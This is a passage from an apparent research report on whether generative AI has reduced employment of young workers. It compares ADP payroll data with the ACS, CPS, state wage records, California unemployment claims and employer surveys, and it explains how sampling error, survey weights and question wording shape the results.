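Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The CPS includes roughly 3,500 employed people aged 22 to 25 in a month, assuming they make up about the same share of workers as in the ADP sample. The table divides them into groups in the same proportions as ADP's workers. For software developers, it uses the actual CPS counts from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the margin applies to the change in that one group.

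| Comparison, workers aged 22–25 | People in one month's CPS | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers, start and end | 23 to 48 | ±40% to ±60% |
| Most against least exposed quintile | 1,350 and 220 | ±20% |
| Two most exposed quintiles against the other three | 2,000 and 1,500 | ±10% |

The CPS is too noisy to track young software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the estimated number of people in such groups often jumps by 20% or more from one month to the next. Comparing the top and bottom quintiles isn't much better, because so few young people work in the least exposed one. But a gap of 19% between the two broad groups should be visible in the CPS. A fall of about 5 points in the share of young workers in exposed jobs, as in the ADP files, should be visible too, because the CPS margin of error for that share is about 2.4 points.

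These margins are somewhat too small, because people in the same household resemble each other and some weights are much larger than others. But a year of surveys reaches about three times as many households as a single month, and averaging over the year could cut the margins by around 40%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plot CPS employment for each quintile and month and find the result too volatile to draw conclusions from, but monthly quintiles are about the noisiest way to use the survey. Pooled into two broad groups and averaged over a year, the CPS could probably confirm or reject a national gap of 19%, though it could not distinguish a gap of 3% from no gap.

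### ADP against the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey (ACS) is slower but much larger. The Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million addresses a year, and the law requires people to answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to repeat their analysis for workers aged 22 to 25, with the same exposure quintiles. The newest ACS data they had were for 2024, so they compared growth from 2022 to 2024 in both sources, averaging ADP's monthly figures over each year.

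In the ADP panel, employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the ACS, it grew 2.2 points less, with a 95% interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The interval includes zero, so the ACS alone doesn't establish that there was a gap by 2024. It also excludes anything near 13 points, so sampling error can't account for the difference between the two sources.

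The ACS covers people whom ADP's panel leaves out, but this does not appear to explain its smaller gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed members of the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and part-timers from the ACS, one group after another, the gap ended up at 1.9 points, slightly further from ADP's figure than before.

The results change when the same workers are divided by sector. The table shows the growth of the most exposed quintile minus that of the least exposed, in percentage points, for full-time civilian employees in the ACS and for the ADP panel.

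| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP / ACS | ADP | ACS (95% interval) | ACS without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% / 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) | −24.4 |
| Goods production | 23% / 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) | +5.6 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18% / 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) | −9.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% / 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) | +11.2 |
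| Leisure and other services | 10% / 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) | −4.2 |
| All sectors | 100% | −13.2 | −1.9 (−5.9 to +2.0) | −4.2 |

In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show almost the same gap. The match is partly luck, because the ACS interval is wide, but even the smallest gap in that interval is 7 points. Employment of young people in this sector's most exposed jobs fell by 8% in the ACS and by 6% in the ADP panel. Most people would expect AI to replace junior work in these offices first, and here a national household survey supports the ADP finding. This agreement doesn't show that AI was the cause, since a slump in technology hiring would affect the same offices.

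The ADP panel and the ACS disagree most about education, health and public administration. In the ADP panel, the sector's most exposed jobs grew 7.4 points less than its least exposed ones, while in the ACS they grew 24.5 points more. Both sources show healthy growth in the most exposed jobs, 7% in ADP and 13% in the ACS, but they disagree about whether the least exposed jobs, such as cleaners and home health aides, grew at all. ADP's clients employed 15% more young people in these jobs in 2024 than in 2022, while the ACS shows a fall of 12%. A fall that steep is hard to believe, because American hospitals and care providers were hiring throughout those years.

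### What the population weights do

Some of that fall is probably an artifact of a change in the survey's weights. For the 2024 ACS, the Census Bureau adopted a better method of estimating net migration from abroad and revised the population totals to which it adjusts the survey. The Bureau says the revision shows most in the weights of people who are not householders, meaning those who live in a home that someone else in the household owns or rents, as many young workers do with parents or roommates. Among young workers in the least exposed jobs, 73% are not householders, compared with 62% in the most exposed, and the average weight of the least exposed group fell by more between 2022 and 2024.

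In the published totals, a fall in survey weights looks the same as a fall in employment. If 1,000 young cleaners answer the survey in both years, but each represents 100 people in 2022 and 95 in 2024, the total drops from 100,000 to 95,000. If the weights of young accountants fall by less, accountants seem to gain on cleaners, and any real decline in accountants relative to cleaners looks smaller than it is.

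To test how much the survey weights matter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weighting them. The ACS gap among all employed young people grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, and among full-time employees from 1.9 to 4.2. In education, health and public administration, the 12% fall in the least exposed jobs became a rise of about 5%, and the sector's difference from ADP narrowed from about 32 points to 19. In trade, transportation and utilities, the two sources nearly matched.

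Unweighted counts can also mislead, because some groups answer less often than others. The Census Bureau uses weights to correct for this, and its new population totals may well be more accurate than the old ones. But a 2022 figure based on the old method and a 2024 figure based on the new one don't measure the same thing. The best estimate of the national gap in 2024 is probably between 2 and 5 points, and sampling error adds several points of uncertainty.

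### Movement between employers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry in particular that young people may have moved to firms outside the ADP panel. If so, the panel would show a loss of young workers, while the ACS would still count them in exposed jobs.

The figures for each quintile suggest this is not the main explanation, at least up to 2024. In every sector of the ADP panel, employment of young people in the least exposed jobs grew by 11% to 17%, so growth for all sectors combined must lie in that range. Subtracting the 13.2-point gap puts the most exposed quintile somewhere between a 2% fall and a 4% rise. In the ACS, full-time employment of young people was flat in the least exposed jobs and fell by about 2% in the most exposed.

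The two sources therefore nearly agree on young people in the most exposed jobs, but they disagree about the comparison group, young people in warehouse, kitchen and cleaning jobs. If many young analysts had left the panel for firms outside it, their employment should have done much worse in the ADP files than in the ACS, and it didn't. The panel's firms grew faster than the economy, which could hide some such movement, but only a few points of it.

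Movement into the panel's firms is more likely. Firms that survive for five and a half years and keep the same payroll company may have hired young warehouse workers and cleaners from employers that shrank or closed. That would raise the growth of less exposed jobs in the panel without changing the national total of those jobs. The kept-pace gap would then overstate how far exposed jobs have fallen behind nationally, even though ADP's count of young people in exposed jobs was about right.

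### How much remains unexplained

Noise and dilution are enough to explain why most CPS studies found no effect. Studies that covered workers of all ages could not have detected a 0.9% loss of employment, and studies of single occupations had too few people in their samples. These results neither refute nor support the ADP study. They do rule out large losses across all exposed jobs, but the ADP study doesn't report such losses.

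The ACS and ADP figures for full-time employees differ by 11.3 points. Ignoring the weights removes 2.3 points of that difference. Coverage explains roughly 2 more, because office sectors with steep gaps make up a third of young workers in the ADP panel but about a fifth in the ACS. That estimate comes from applying the ACS's sector shares to ADP's sector gaps, and it is approximate because exposed and less exposed workers are spread differently across sectors. About 7 points remain, but the ACS has a sampling error of 4 points, so the remainder could be as low as 3 or as high as 11.

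The remaining difference has no established explanation. Faster growth of less exposed jobs at ADP's surviving clients fits the figures best. This is also a difference in coverage, but sector shares don't capture it. Differences in how ADP and the Census Bureau code occupations could also contribute, as could an undercount in the ACS of young people in low-paid work, beyond what the weights explain.

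These comparisons cover 2022 to 2024. By the middle of 2026, the gap between the top and bottom quintiles in the ADP panel had widened from 13.2 to about 20.5 points, but the 2024 ACS can't show whether it also widened nationally. For 2024, professional, information and financial services are the only part of the economy where both sources show a large gap. Outside those industries, the ADP figure should not be read as a national one. To find out whether young people moved between employers, researchers need data that follow workers from firm to firm, including firms that ADP doesn't serve. The wage records that employers file with their states are one example.

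## Government records of wages and unemployment claims

American employers pay a tax that funds unemployment benefits, and every quarter they must report to their state what they paid each employee. These reports, called unemployment insurance wage records, include firms too small or too new for most surveys to reach, as well as the clients of every payroll company.

These filings are the basis for the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), the near-complete count of jobs that ADP uses to check its own figures. States also send the individual wage records to the Census Bureau, which links workers to their employers (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). The bureau uses the linked records to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which give employment, hires, separations and earnings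 by age, industry and state.

If a 23-year-old leaves an ADP client for a start-up that doesn't use ADP, the QWI count both the separation and the hire, while the ADP panel records only the separation. The QWI can therefore show whether young people have moved to firms outside the panel. But in November 2026, the newest QWI figures covered the end of 2025. Most states also don't ask employers for each worker's occupation, though some economists want states to collect it.

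### Industry as a stand-in for occupation

When records don't list workers' occupations, researchers score industries instead. They multiply each occupation's exposure score, β, by its share of the industry's staff and add up the results. If 60% of the staff have jobs that score 0.7 and 40% have jobs that score 0.2, the industry's score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) calculates similar averages from job postings, ranging from 0.24 in hotels and restaurants to 0.58 in finance and insurance, with health care at 0.35. Because everyone in an industry gets the same score, a bank's cleaners count as more exposed than a hospital's accountants.

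This mixing usually makes an effect on exposed occupations look smaller. Suppose 70% of young workers in exposed industries have exposed occupations, compared with 30% in other industries, and AI reduces employment in those occupations by 20% in every industry. Employment then falls by 14% in the exposed industries and 6% in the others, so the 20% loss appears as a gap of 8 points. But a slump in banking or software would make the effect look larger, because cleaners and programmers would both lose their jobs and the whole loss would look like an effect of exposure.

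### Hires of 22- to 24-year-olds

*You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the QWI to study 22- to 24-year-olds. It divides the data into cells, each covering one industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the fifth of cells most exposed to AI, hires of young people dropped right after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, to the middle of 2025, young people's employment in those cells fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while it was stable in less exposed industries. Lower hiring was the main cause, as in the ADP files. Young people's earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

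By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but that doesn't mean the lost jobs had come back. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, and the number employed had shrunk. Suppose exposed firms employ 1,000 young people, and each quarter they hire 200 and lose 200 who leave or turn 25. The hiring rate is 20%. After a period of weak hiring, they employ 880, so they need only 176 hires a quarter to get back to 20%. If a fifth of the group still leaves or turns 25 each quarter, employment stops falling but stays at 880, 120 below where it started.

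Tucker also reports evidence against a simple AI explanation. When Tucker compares young workers with older ones as well as exposed industries with others, employment, hiring and separations show some signs of shifting around the start of the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT. Remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations are two possible reasons. Even so, when ChatGPT came out, hiring to replace departing young workers dropped abruptly compared with hiring to replace older workers in the same industries.

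Interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023. AI-exposed industries don't usually react more than others to unexpected rate changes, but Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points. It could not explain the sudden fall in hires.

Such a sudden change is hard to explain by AI replacing work, since few employers can have reorganized junior jobs around a chatbot within a few months. Some may have paused hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. The technology industry's pandemic hiring boom also ended at about the same time, which would have reduced hiring too.

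*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) extends the QWI comparison to the end of 2025, using 21 states whose records go back far enough for historical comparisons. The table shows the change in private employment from an average of late 2021 to September 2022. The figure for older workers in other industries follows from the paper's other results.

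| Age | Most exposed fifth of industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

For young workers, this is a kept-pace gap of 1 − 0.87 / 1.09, or about 20%. That happens to be almost the same as ADP's 19%, although the age band, the dates and the definition of exposure all differ. Because the records include nearly all private employers in those states, the result makes it unlikely that the weakness in the ADP files is just a peculiarity of ADP's clients. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also describes Tucker's patterns as broadly consistent with the payroll study.

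But the wage records can't settle the disagreement between ADP and the American Community Survey, because they sort people by industry and the survey sorts them by occupation. If a young accountant joins a hospital instead of a bank, the QWI would show a loss in exposed work and the survey wouldn't, because accounting is an exposed occupation but health care isn't an exposed industry. This may be part of the explanation, since the survey found that young people's employment in exposed jobs grew by 13% in education, health and public administration between 2022 and 2024.

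Meng and Chen then applied the same industry ranking to two earlier recessions and their aftermath. Relative to older workers, young people in exposed industries lost 16.8 log points after 2001 and 19.3 after 2008, compared with 17.8 in the recent period. Chatbots did not cause the first two declines. However, employment in exposed industries fell only for young workers in the recent period, whereas it also fell for older workers in the earlier two.

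They also randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector. About 12% of the shuffles produced a result as extreme as the real one, so the gap depends heavily on which sectors were struggling and only weakly on which industries within them were more exposed. Tucker finds somewhat stronger evidence that exposure matters, with lower employment and hiring in the more exposed industries of most sectors.

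### Growth in exposed industries

Makridis and Johnston used the same family of records but found that employment was higher where exposure to AI was greater. They used the QCEW for 2017 to 2024 and measured each state's and industry's exposure by the occupations it employed before the pandemic. By 2024, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure went with about 10% more output and 3.9% more employment, and they conclude that AI is not destroying jobs.

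Both results can be right, because the QCEW doesn't record age. Suppose an exposed industry has 1,000 employees, 60 of them aged 22 to 24. If employment in that age group falls by 12%, the industry loses about 7 people. If employment among the rest grows by 5%, it gains 47. Total employment rises by 4%, and that total doesn't show that entry-level work has shrunk.

In data for a whole sector, new jobs at one kind of firm can offset losses at another. Makridis and Johnston see their use of sector-level data as a strength because it includes new firms and workers who have changed employers. They find no significant change in employment where AI can do tasks without a person. The gain of about 4% comes from work in which people and AI collaborate.

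The results also depend on the starting date. Tucker's 12% fall begins at the end of 2022, while Makridis and Johnston include the boom before it. An industry that grew by 10% in 2021 and 2022 and then shrank by 4% would count as growing in their study but shrinking in Tucker's.

That boom also weakens their causal claim. They attribute gains that began in 2021 to early AI tools for business, such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. But Copilot was then only in limited preview, and such tools are unlikely to have already raised the output of whole sectors. Pandemic demand for software and remote office work is a more likely cause. Their study is good evidence that total employment in exposed industries had not collapsed by 2024, but it doesn't test whether those industries were hiring fewer graduates.

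In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels used workers' own reports of AI use from 2025 and early 2026 instead of exposure. Linked worker and employer records up to 2024 showed somewhat higher employment in industries and states with heavier use, but the estimates were imprecise. AI use was also measured after the growth it is supposed to explain, so the link may exist because thriving firms bought more AI.

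### Records from other countries

Evidence from France resembles the ADP results, in which hiring and separations both fell. Meng and Chen cite a study by Palladino and colleagues that uses data on the start and end of permanent contracts. It found less hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs, and fewer contracts ending. Because the data cover only permanent jobs, an employer who switched young recruits to temporary contracts would add to the apparent decline in hiring without offering less work.

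Labor law can itself create an age gap in job losses. Meng and Chen describe a Swedish study of employers that considers legal incentives to keep longer-serving staff. If these incentives lead employers to cut their newest workers first, a downturn from any cause will hit young workers hardest. In Denmark, researchers matched AI use to employment registers and found no decline in early-career jobs specific to firms that adopted AI.

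### Unemployment claims

Unemployment claims signal job loss much sooner than wage records do, and in California each claim includes an occupation that the applicant picks from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches these occupations to AI exposure scores and counts an occupation as highly exposed if its score (β) is at least 0.49, which puts it in the top quarter.

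California's unemployment records show no surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) reports that the seasonally adjusted average for highly exposed occupations fell by about 1.3% in October, to 49,800 claims a month.

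Some groups did worse. Among bachelor's degree holders in highly exposed jobs, monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed occupations rose by more than half. They were also high in information and professional services across the state.

Hyman and colleagues mostly describe these increases as an early signal that they can't conclusively attribute to AI, but in one passage they write that the Bay Area pattern indicates AI has played a role. The timing gives little support for that. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT's release, and graduates' claims peaked in mid-2023, when AI tools were far weaker than they are now. Layoffs after the technology industry's pandemic hiring spree explain the peak more easily,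 though they explain less well why claims remained above pre-pandemic levels three years later.

To check whether unemployment claims would reveal AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues picked six large employers that had publicly announced job cuts linked to AI. They took the planned dates from the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. Workers at these firms filed about 100 claims a week before the cuts. Claims jumped in the week of the cuts, mostly among people in jobs exposed to AI, and about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The test shows that claims data can reveal a large layoff quickly, but not that AI caused the cuts, because the researchers chose the firms partly from company statements and press reports.

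Claims are much worse at detecting a hiring slowdown. To qualify for benefits, a person must have earned enough in a previous job and lost it through no fault of their own. The firm described earlier that shrank from 100 employees to 64 by not replacing people who quit or retired would generate almost no claims. The graduates it would have hired can't claim benefits for a job they never had. Many young people who do lose a job haven't worked long enough to qualify, or don't know that they can apply. Hyman and colleagues find no disproportionate rise in claims by young people, which they say is unsurprising for these reasons.

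The Californian result is therefore evidence against a wave of layoffs in the country's most AI-intensive state. It fits the ADP study, which found a fall in hiring and no relative rise in separations among young people in exposed jobs. The claims also omit self-employed people and those who find new work quickly, so they miss some displaced freelancers and programmers.

### Correcting the monthly job numbers

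The Bureau of Labor Statistics also uses the wage records to check its faster payroll survey. Each year, it replaces the survey's March figure with a count based mainly on the QCEW and spreads the correction evenly over the preceding months. The final correction for March 2025 was −862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, according to the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Spreading that correction over a year lowers each month's job growth by about 72,000, even if most of the error arose in just a few months.

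The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated this correction at −911,000, in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). The correction for March 2024 was −598,000, according to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). In August, the *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) gave a far smaller preliminary figure of −79,000, or 0.1%, for March 2026. The final figure is due in February 2027. Ignoring the sign, the average correction over ten years is 0.2%.

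Errors of this size are large compared with the effect researchers are looking for. If ADP's gap applied to the whole country, it would equal about 0.9% of employment, built up over three and a half years. The survey was wrong by more than half that in a single year.

Some of the industries most exposed to AI have even larger errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated March 2024 employment by 1.7% in professional and business services and by 2.1% in information, which includes software publishing. Professional and business services accounted for 380,000 of the 635,000 private jobs that the correction removed. Anyone looking for AI's effects in the monthly figures would have seen more jobs in office industries than there were. But two years earlier, the bureau had underestimated employment in information by 2.7%.

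ADP uses the QCEW in a similar way. Decker, in *Bias in data*, an explanation published by the company, shows that manufacturing employment grew far faster at ADP's clients than in the census between 2010 and 2023. For each year, ADP therefore fits a straight line between the two series:

corrected employment = *m* × raw employment + *b*

It chooses *m* and *b* to bring its figures as close as possible to the census. The correction for the newest year keeps changing as more census data arrive, so the most recent figures are the least certain.

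Federal Reserve economists Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) compared the two sources more directly in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*. They built an index from ADP's files, weighted by industry and employer size, then checked it and the official survey against the yearly counts for 2008 to 2017, using the uncorrected estimates. The survey was closer in six years and the ADP index in four. The typical error was 0.36% for the survey and 0.49% for the ADP index, which overestimated job growth in every year from 2013 to 2017.

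ADP was more accurate than the survey during the financial crisis and its aftermath. From 2008 to 2010, its average error was about 200,000 jobs, compared with 490,000 for the survey. The survey can't sample new businesses until they are about a year old, so the bureau estimates the net effect of firms opening and closing from past patterns. During the recession, fewer firms opened than those patterns implied. AI could cause the same kind of error if it suddenly changed how many businesses start or how many people they hire.

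For monthly changes there is no complete count to compare with. Cajner and colleagues treated each source as the true change plus random error and calculated how much weight each deserves. The less noisy a source is, the more weight it gets:

weight on ADP = survey error variance / (survey error variance + ADP error variance)

The two variances were nearly equal, so the weight was 0.49. When the household survey was used in place of ADP, the survey's weight was only 0.04 because its monthly employment total is so noisy.

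The combined estimate had a standard error of about 34,000 jobs, compared with 65,000 for the official survey. This comparison exaggerates ADP's contribution because the method also smooths the figures over time. *Tracking the Labor Market with "Big Data"* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2019) reports that using the survey alone in the same kind of model makes the margin of error about 20% wider. Adding ADP's files therefore improves the estimate moderately.

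The improvement also depends on reweighting ADP's data to resemble the country. Cajner and colleagues found that the unweighted series had a markedly different growth trend, which is another reason to be cautious about the unweighted headcounts behind the 19% gap. Even the weighted figures are rough from month to month. The Richmond Fed found that from 2022 to 2025, ADP's estimate of monthly job growth came within 25% of the official one less than half the time.

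## What employers say in surveys

Payroll and wage records don't include employers' reasons for hiring or cutting staff, so several American institutions now regularly ask firms whether they use AI and how it has affected their staff numbers. Most employers say it has had no effect on them.

The largest of these surveys is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses of all sizes. The bureau divides the sample into six panels and surveys each one every 12 weeks for a year, so it gets new results every two weeks. For about three months from November 2025, it added more detailed questions about AI, and roughly 117,000 businesses answered, about a tenth of the sample. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms were using AI in at least one business function and that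 AI had reduced employment at 2% of firms.

Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report job losses. Reported losses may therefore be low partly because most firms had built little AI into their operations by early 2026.

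Yotzov and colleagues combined four surveys of senior executives, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, executives chose one of five answers about AI's effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. In the United States 89% chose "no impact", as did 95% in Germany and 81% in Australia. Yotzov and colleagues counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%, and calculated an average employment loss of 0.09% in the United States and 0.14% in Britain, and small gains in Germany and Australia.

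Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta also survey a panel of American finance chiefs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 748 responses from late 2025 and early 2026, mostly from this panel. The median firm had 118 employees. On average, the executives estimated that AI's effect on their firms' total employment in 2025 was about zero.

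In the most recent survey, in August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked only firms in and around New York City and northern New Jersey what they had done in the previous six months. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), published on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that 4% of the service firms that used AI had laid people off because of it, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained workers. No manufacturer reported AI layoffs.

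### Why adoption rates range from 18% to 78%

The surveys differ far more on how many firms use AI than on what it has done to jobs.

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau (BTOS), late 2025 | Firms, each counted once | 18% |
| Same survey, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed executives, November 2025 | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% (54% for language models) |
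| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| New York Fed, August 2026 | Firms in the region | 61% of service firms, 51% of manufacturers |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the first, third and fourth of these surveys and suggests that their results differ probably mainly because of whom each one counts. In the BTOS, a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its number of employees, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. Everyone at a firm that uses AI counts as working for an AI user, including people who have never used a chatbot, so the result should be higher than in a survey that asks workers about their own use.

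However, weighting the BTOS by employment raises its rate only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau and the Atlanta Fed. Much of the rest probably comes from the wording. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies that includes robotics, image processing and visual content creation, and counts a firm as a user if it has any of them. But even its figure for language models alone is 22 points above the Census Bureau's weighted figure for AI of any kind.

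A change to a Census Bureau survey shows how much wording matters. Until October 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November it began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% among manufacturers and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The new question caused the jump, so anyone comparing AI adoption with employment over time has to treat November 2025 as a break in the series.

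The new question may still miss many firms that use AI. European statistical offices ask firms about eight specific AI technologies, and the share using any of them for any purpose is about five times the share using AI in production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI in production. If the European ratio held in the United States, about 34% would have used it for some purpose, twice the share measured with the new question. The St. Louis Fed suspects that one general question misses uses that a list of technologies would catch.

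Survey answers also depend on who fills in the form. Allen reports that 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses it, now that many companies present AI as a sign of efficiency. Some employees use AI without any formal decision by the firm. In the BTOS, employees used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

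Adoption rates can also be high even when firms use AI only a little. Among firms that used AI in the New York Fed's survey, 17% of employees worked with it at the median service firm and 7% at the median manufacturer. Three quarters of service firms called their investment in AI minimal to modest, which in some cases meant free tools.

These differences also affect how common job losses appear, because some surveys report them as a share of firms that use AI and others as a share of all firms. In the New York Fed's survey, 4% of service firms that use AI reported layoffs, which is about 2.4% of all service firms surveyed. A narrower definition of AI use would count fewer firms as users, which could make the same layoffs look more common.

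### When 99% of firms report no effect

Suppose 100 firms answer a survey. One has 10,000 employees and has cut 5% of them, or 500 jobs, because of AI. The other 99 have 20 employees each and have changed nothing. If everyone answers truthfully, 99% of firms report no effect, but the 500 lost jobs are 4.2% of the 11,980 the firms had in total. Averaging the percentage cuts across firms also understates the loss, because 5% at one firm and zero at the other 99 average to 0.05%.

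American employment is concentrated in much the same way. According to Allen, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of workers. The 2% of firms at which Bonney and colleagues found job losses could therefore employ a tiny part of the workforce or more than half of it. Even if we knew how many people those firms employed, we might not know how many jobs were lost. The bureau's first set of extra AI questions, as reproduced on omb.report, a website with federal survey forms, included one about planned AI use. It offered only three answers: employment would increase, decrease or not change, so a firm expecting to lose one job would have given the same answer as a firm expecting to lose 1,000.

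The survey of finance chiefs shows how much weighting can change a result. The average firm expected AI to reduce its employment by 0.1% in 2026. When Baslandze and colleagues adjusted the sample to match the national mix of industries and firm sizes, and gave firms with more employees more weight, the expected loss was 0.4%, or about 502,000 jobs. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 78,000 to 925,000. The weighted loss is larger because big companies expected cuts while small ones expected slight growth.

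Yotzov and colleagues' American figures may avoid this problem. They describe 78% as the share of firms using AI, but Allen describes the same number, from the same Atlanta Fed survey, as weighted by employment. If they also weighted the answers about jobs by employment, the firms reporting no effect have 89% of the employees. The finding that most American employers see no effect would then hold for large firms too.

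### Losses that don't look like cuts

Weighting cannot correct an answer that leaves out the jobs a firm left unfilled. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees in 500 teams. Over a year, 100 team leaders each decide not to replace a junior who has left, because AI now does enough of the work. The company has lost 1% of its jobs without dismissing anyone, but the finance chief who fills in the survey sees only that headcount is slightly below budget, which could have many causes.

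The answer options can also hide such a loss. In the survey of finance chiefs, the smallest decrease an executive can report is 1% to 5%, and anything less counts as "little to no change". The payroll data suggest a shortfall of about 1% of jobs, so an executive whose firm matched that average would be on the border between the two answers.

The finance chiefs answered a question about how AI had "affected" total employment over the past 12 months, and they also had to decide what to compare their employment with. The firm described earlier had planned to grow from 100 to 110 people but stayed at 100 because of AI. Its employment is unchanged from last year but 9% below the plan, and the right answer would be a decrease of 5.1% to 10%. Economists would compare employment with the plan, but a busy executive may well compare it with last year.

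The New York Fed explicitly asks firms whether they hired fewer people than they would have without AI. Among service firms that use AI, nearly four times as many reported hiring fewer people as reported layoffs. This fits the payroll and wage records, in which lower hiring accounted for most of the drop in employment. But the share of firms doesn't show how many fewer people they hired, or whether the 13% that hired more made up the difference.

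Job losses and gains within a firm can also cancel out when a survey asks about total employment. On average, the finance chiefs expected routine clerical jobs to fall by 0.76 percentage points as a share of their workforce in 2026, and skilled technical jobs to rise by 0.62 points. In a firm that stayed at 1,000 people, that would mean about eight fewer clerks, six more technicians and two more people in other jobs. Its finance chief would correctly report no change in total employment.

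Other losses happen outside the firm that uses AI. If a retailer starts writing its product descriptions with AI and drops its copywriting agency, the retailer still employs the same number of people. The agency's owner may report losing a client rather than an effect of the agency's own use of AI, and if the agency closes, nobody is left to answer the survey. Surveys of existing firms also miss jobs at companies that AI has helped to start. Baslandze and colleagues point out that these jobs could make the net loss smaller than they estimate.

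Some questions ask about past and expected replacement together. The finance chiefs were asked to describe the roles of employees who "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools", and 44% named at least some. That figure may include firms that had not yet replaced anyone. The same executives put AI's average effect on employment in 2025 at about zero, so much of the replacement they described must have been expected, or too small to change the total.

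### Expected and reported effects

Executives expect much larger job losses than they report having seen so far.

| Survey | Reported effect on employment | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Fed, US executives | −0.09% over three years | −1.2% over the next three |
| Bank of England, UK executives | −0.14% over three years | −1.4% over the next three |
| All four countries | About zero over three years | −0.7% over the next three |
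| US finance chiefs, weighted | About zero in 2025 | −0.4% in 2026 |

The two American forecasts agree closely, since a loss of 1.2% over three years is 0.4% a year. They come from different panels, although the Atlanta Fed helps to run both. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected a cut of 1.4%. Yotzov and colleagues also asked American employees the same questions, and they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

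About two thirds of the reduction in jobs that British firms expect would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving. This estimate is based on a small group of firms, because only half of those in the January 2026 survey could receive the question, and only those that expected job losses answered it.

Employers' earlier forecasts of AI layoffs were too high. In the New York Fed's August 2025 survey, 13% of the service firms that used AI expected it to lead to layoffs within six months, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn’t rapidly replacing jobs yet*. About the same share had expected this in 2024. Yet only 1% reported such layoffs in 2025, and 4% did in 2026. The forecasts made each August run to February, while the next August's reports cover only the six months after that. The forecasts could still have been right, but only if most of the layoffs happened in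 the half-years that the later surveys didn't cover.

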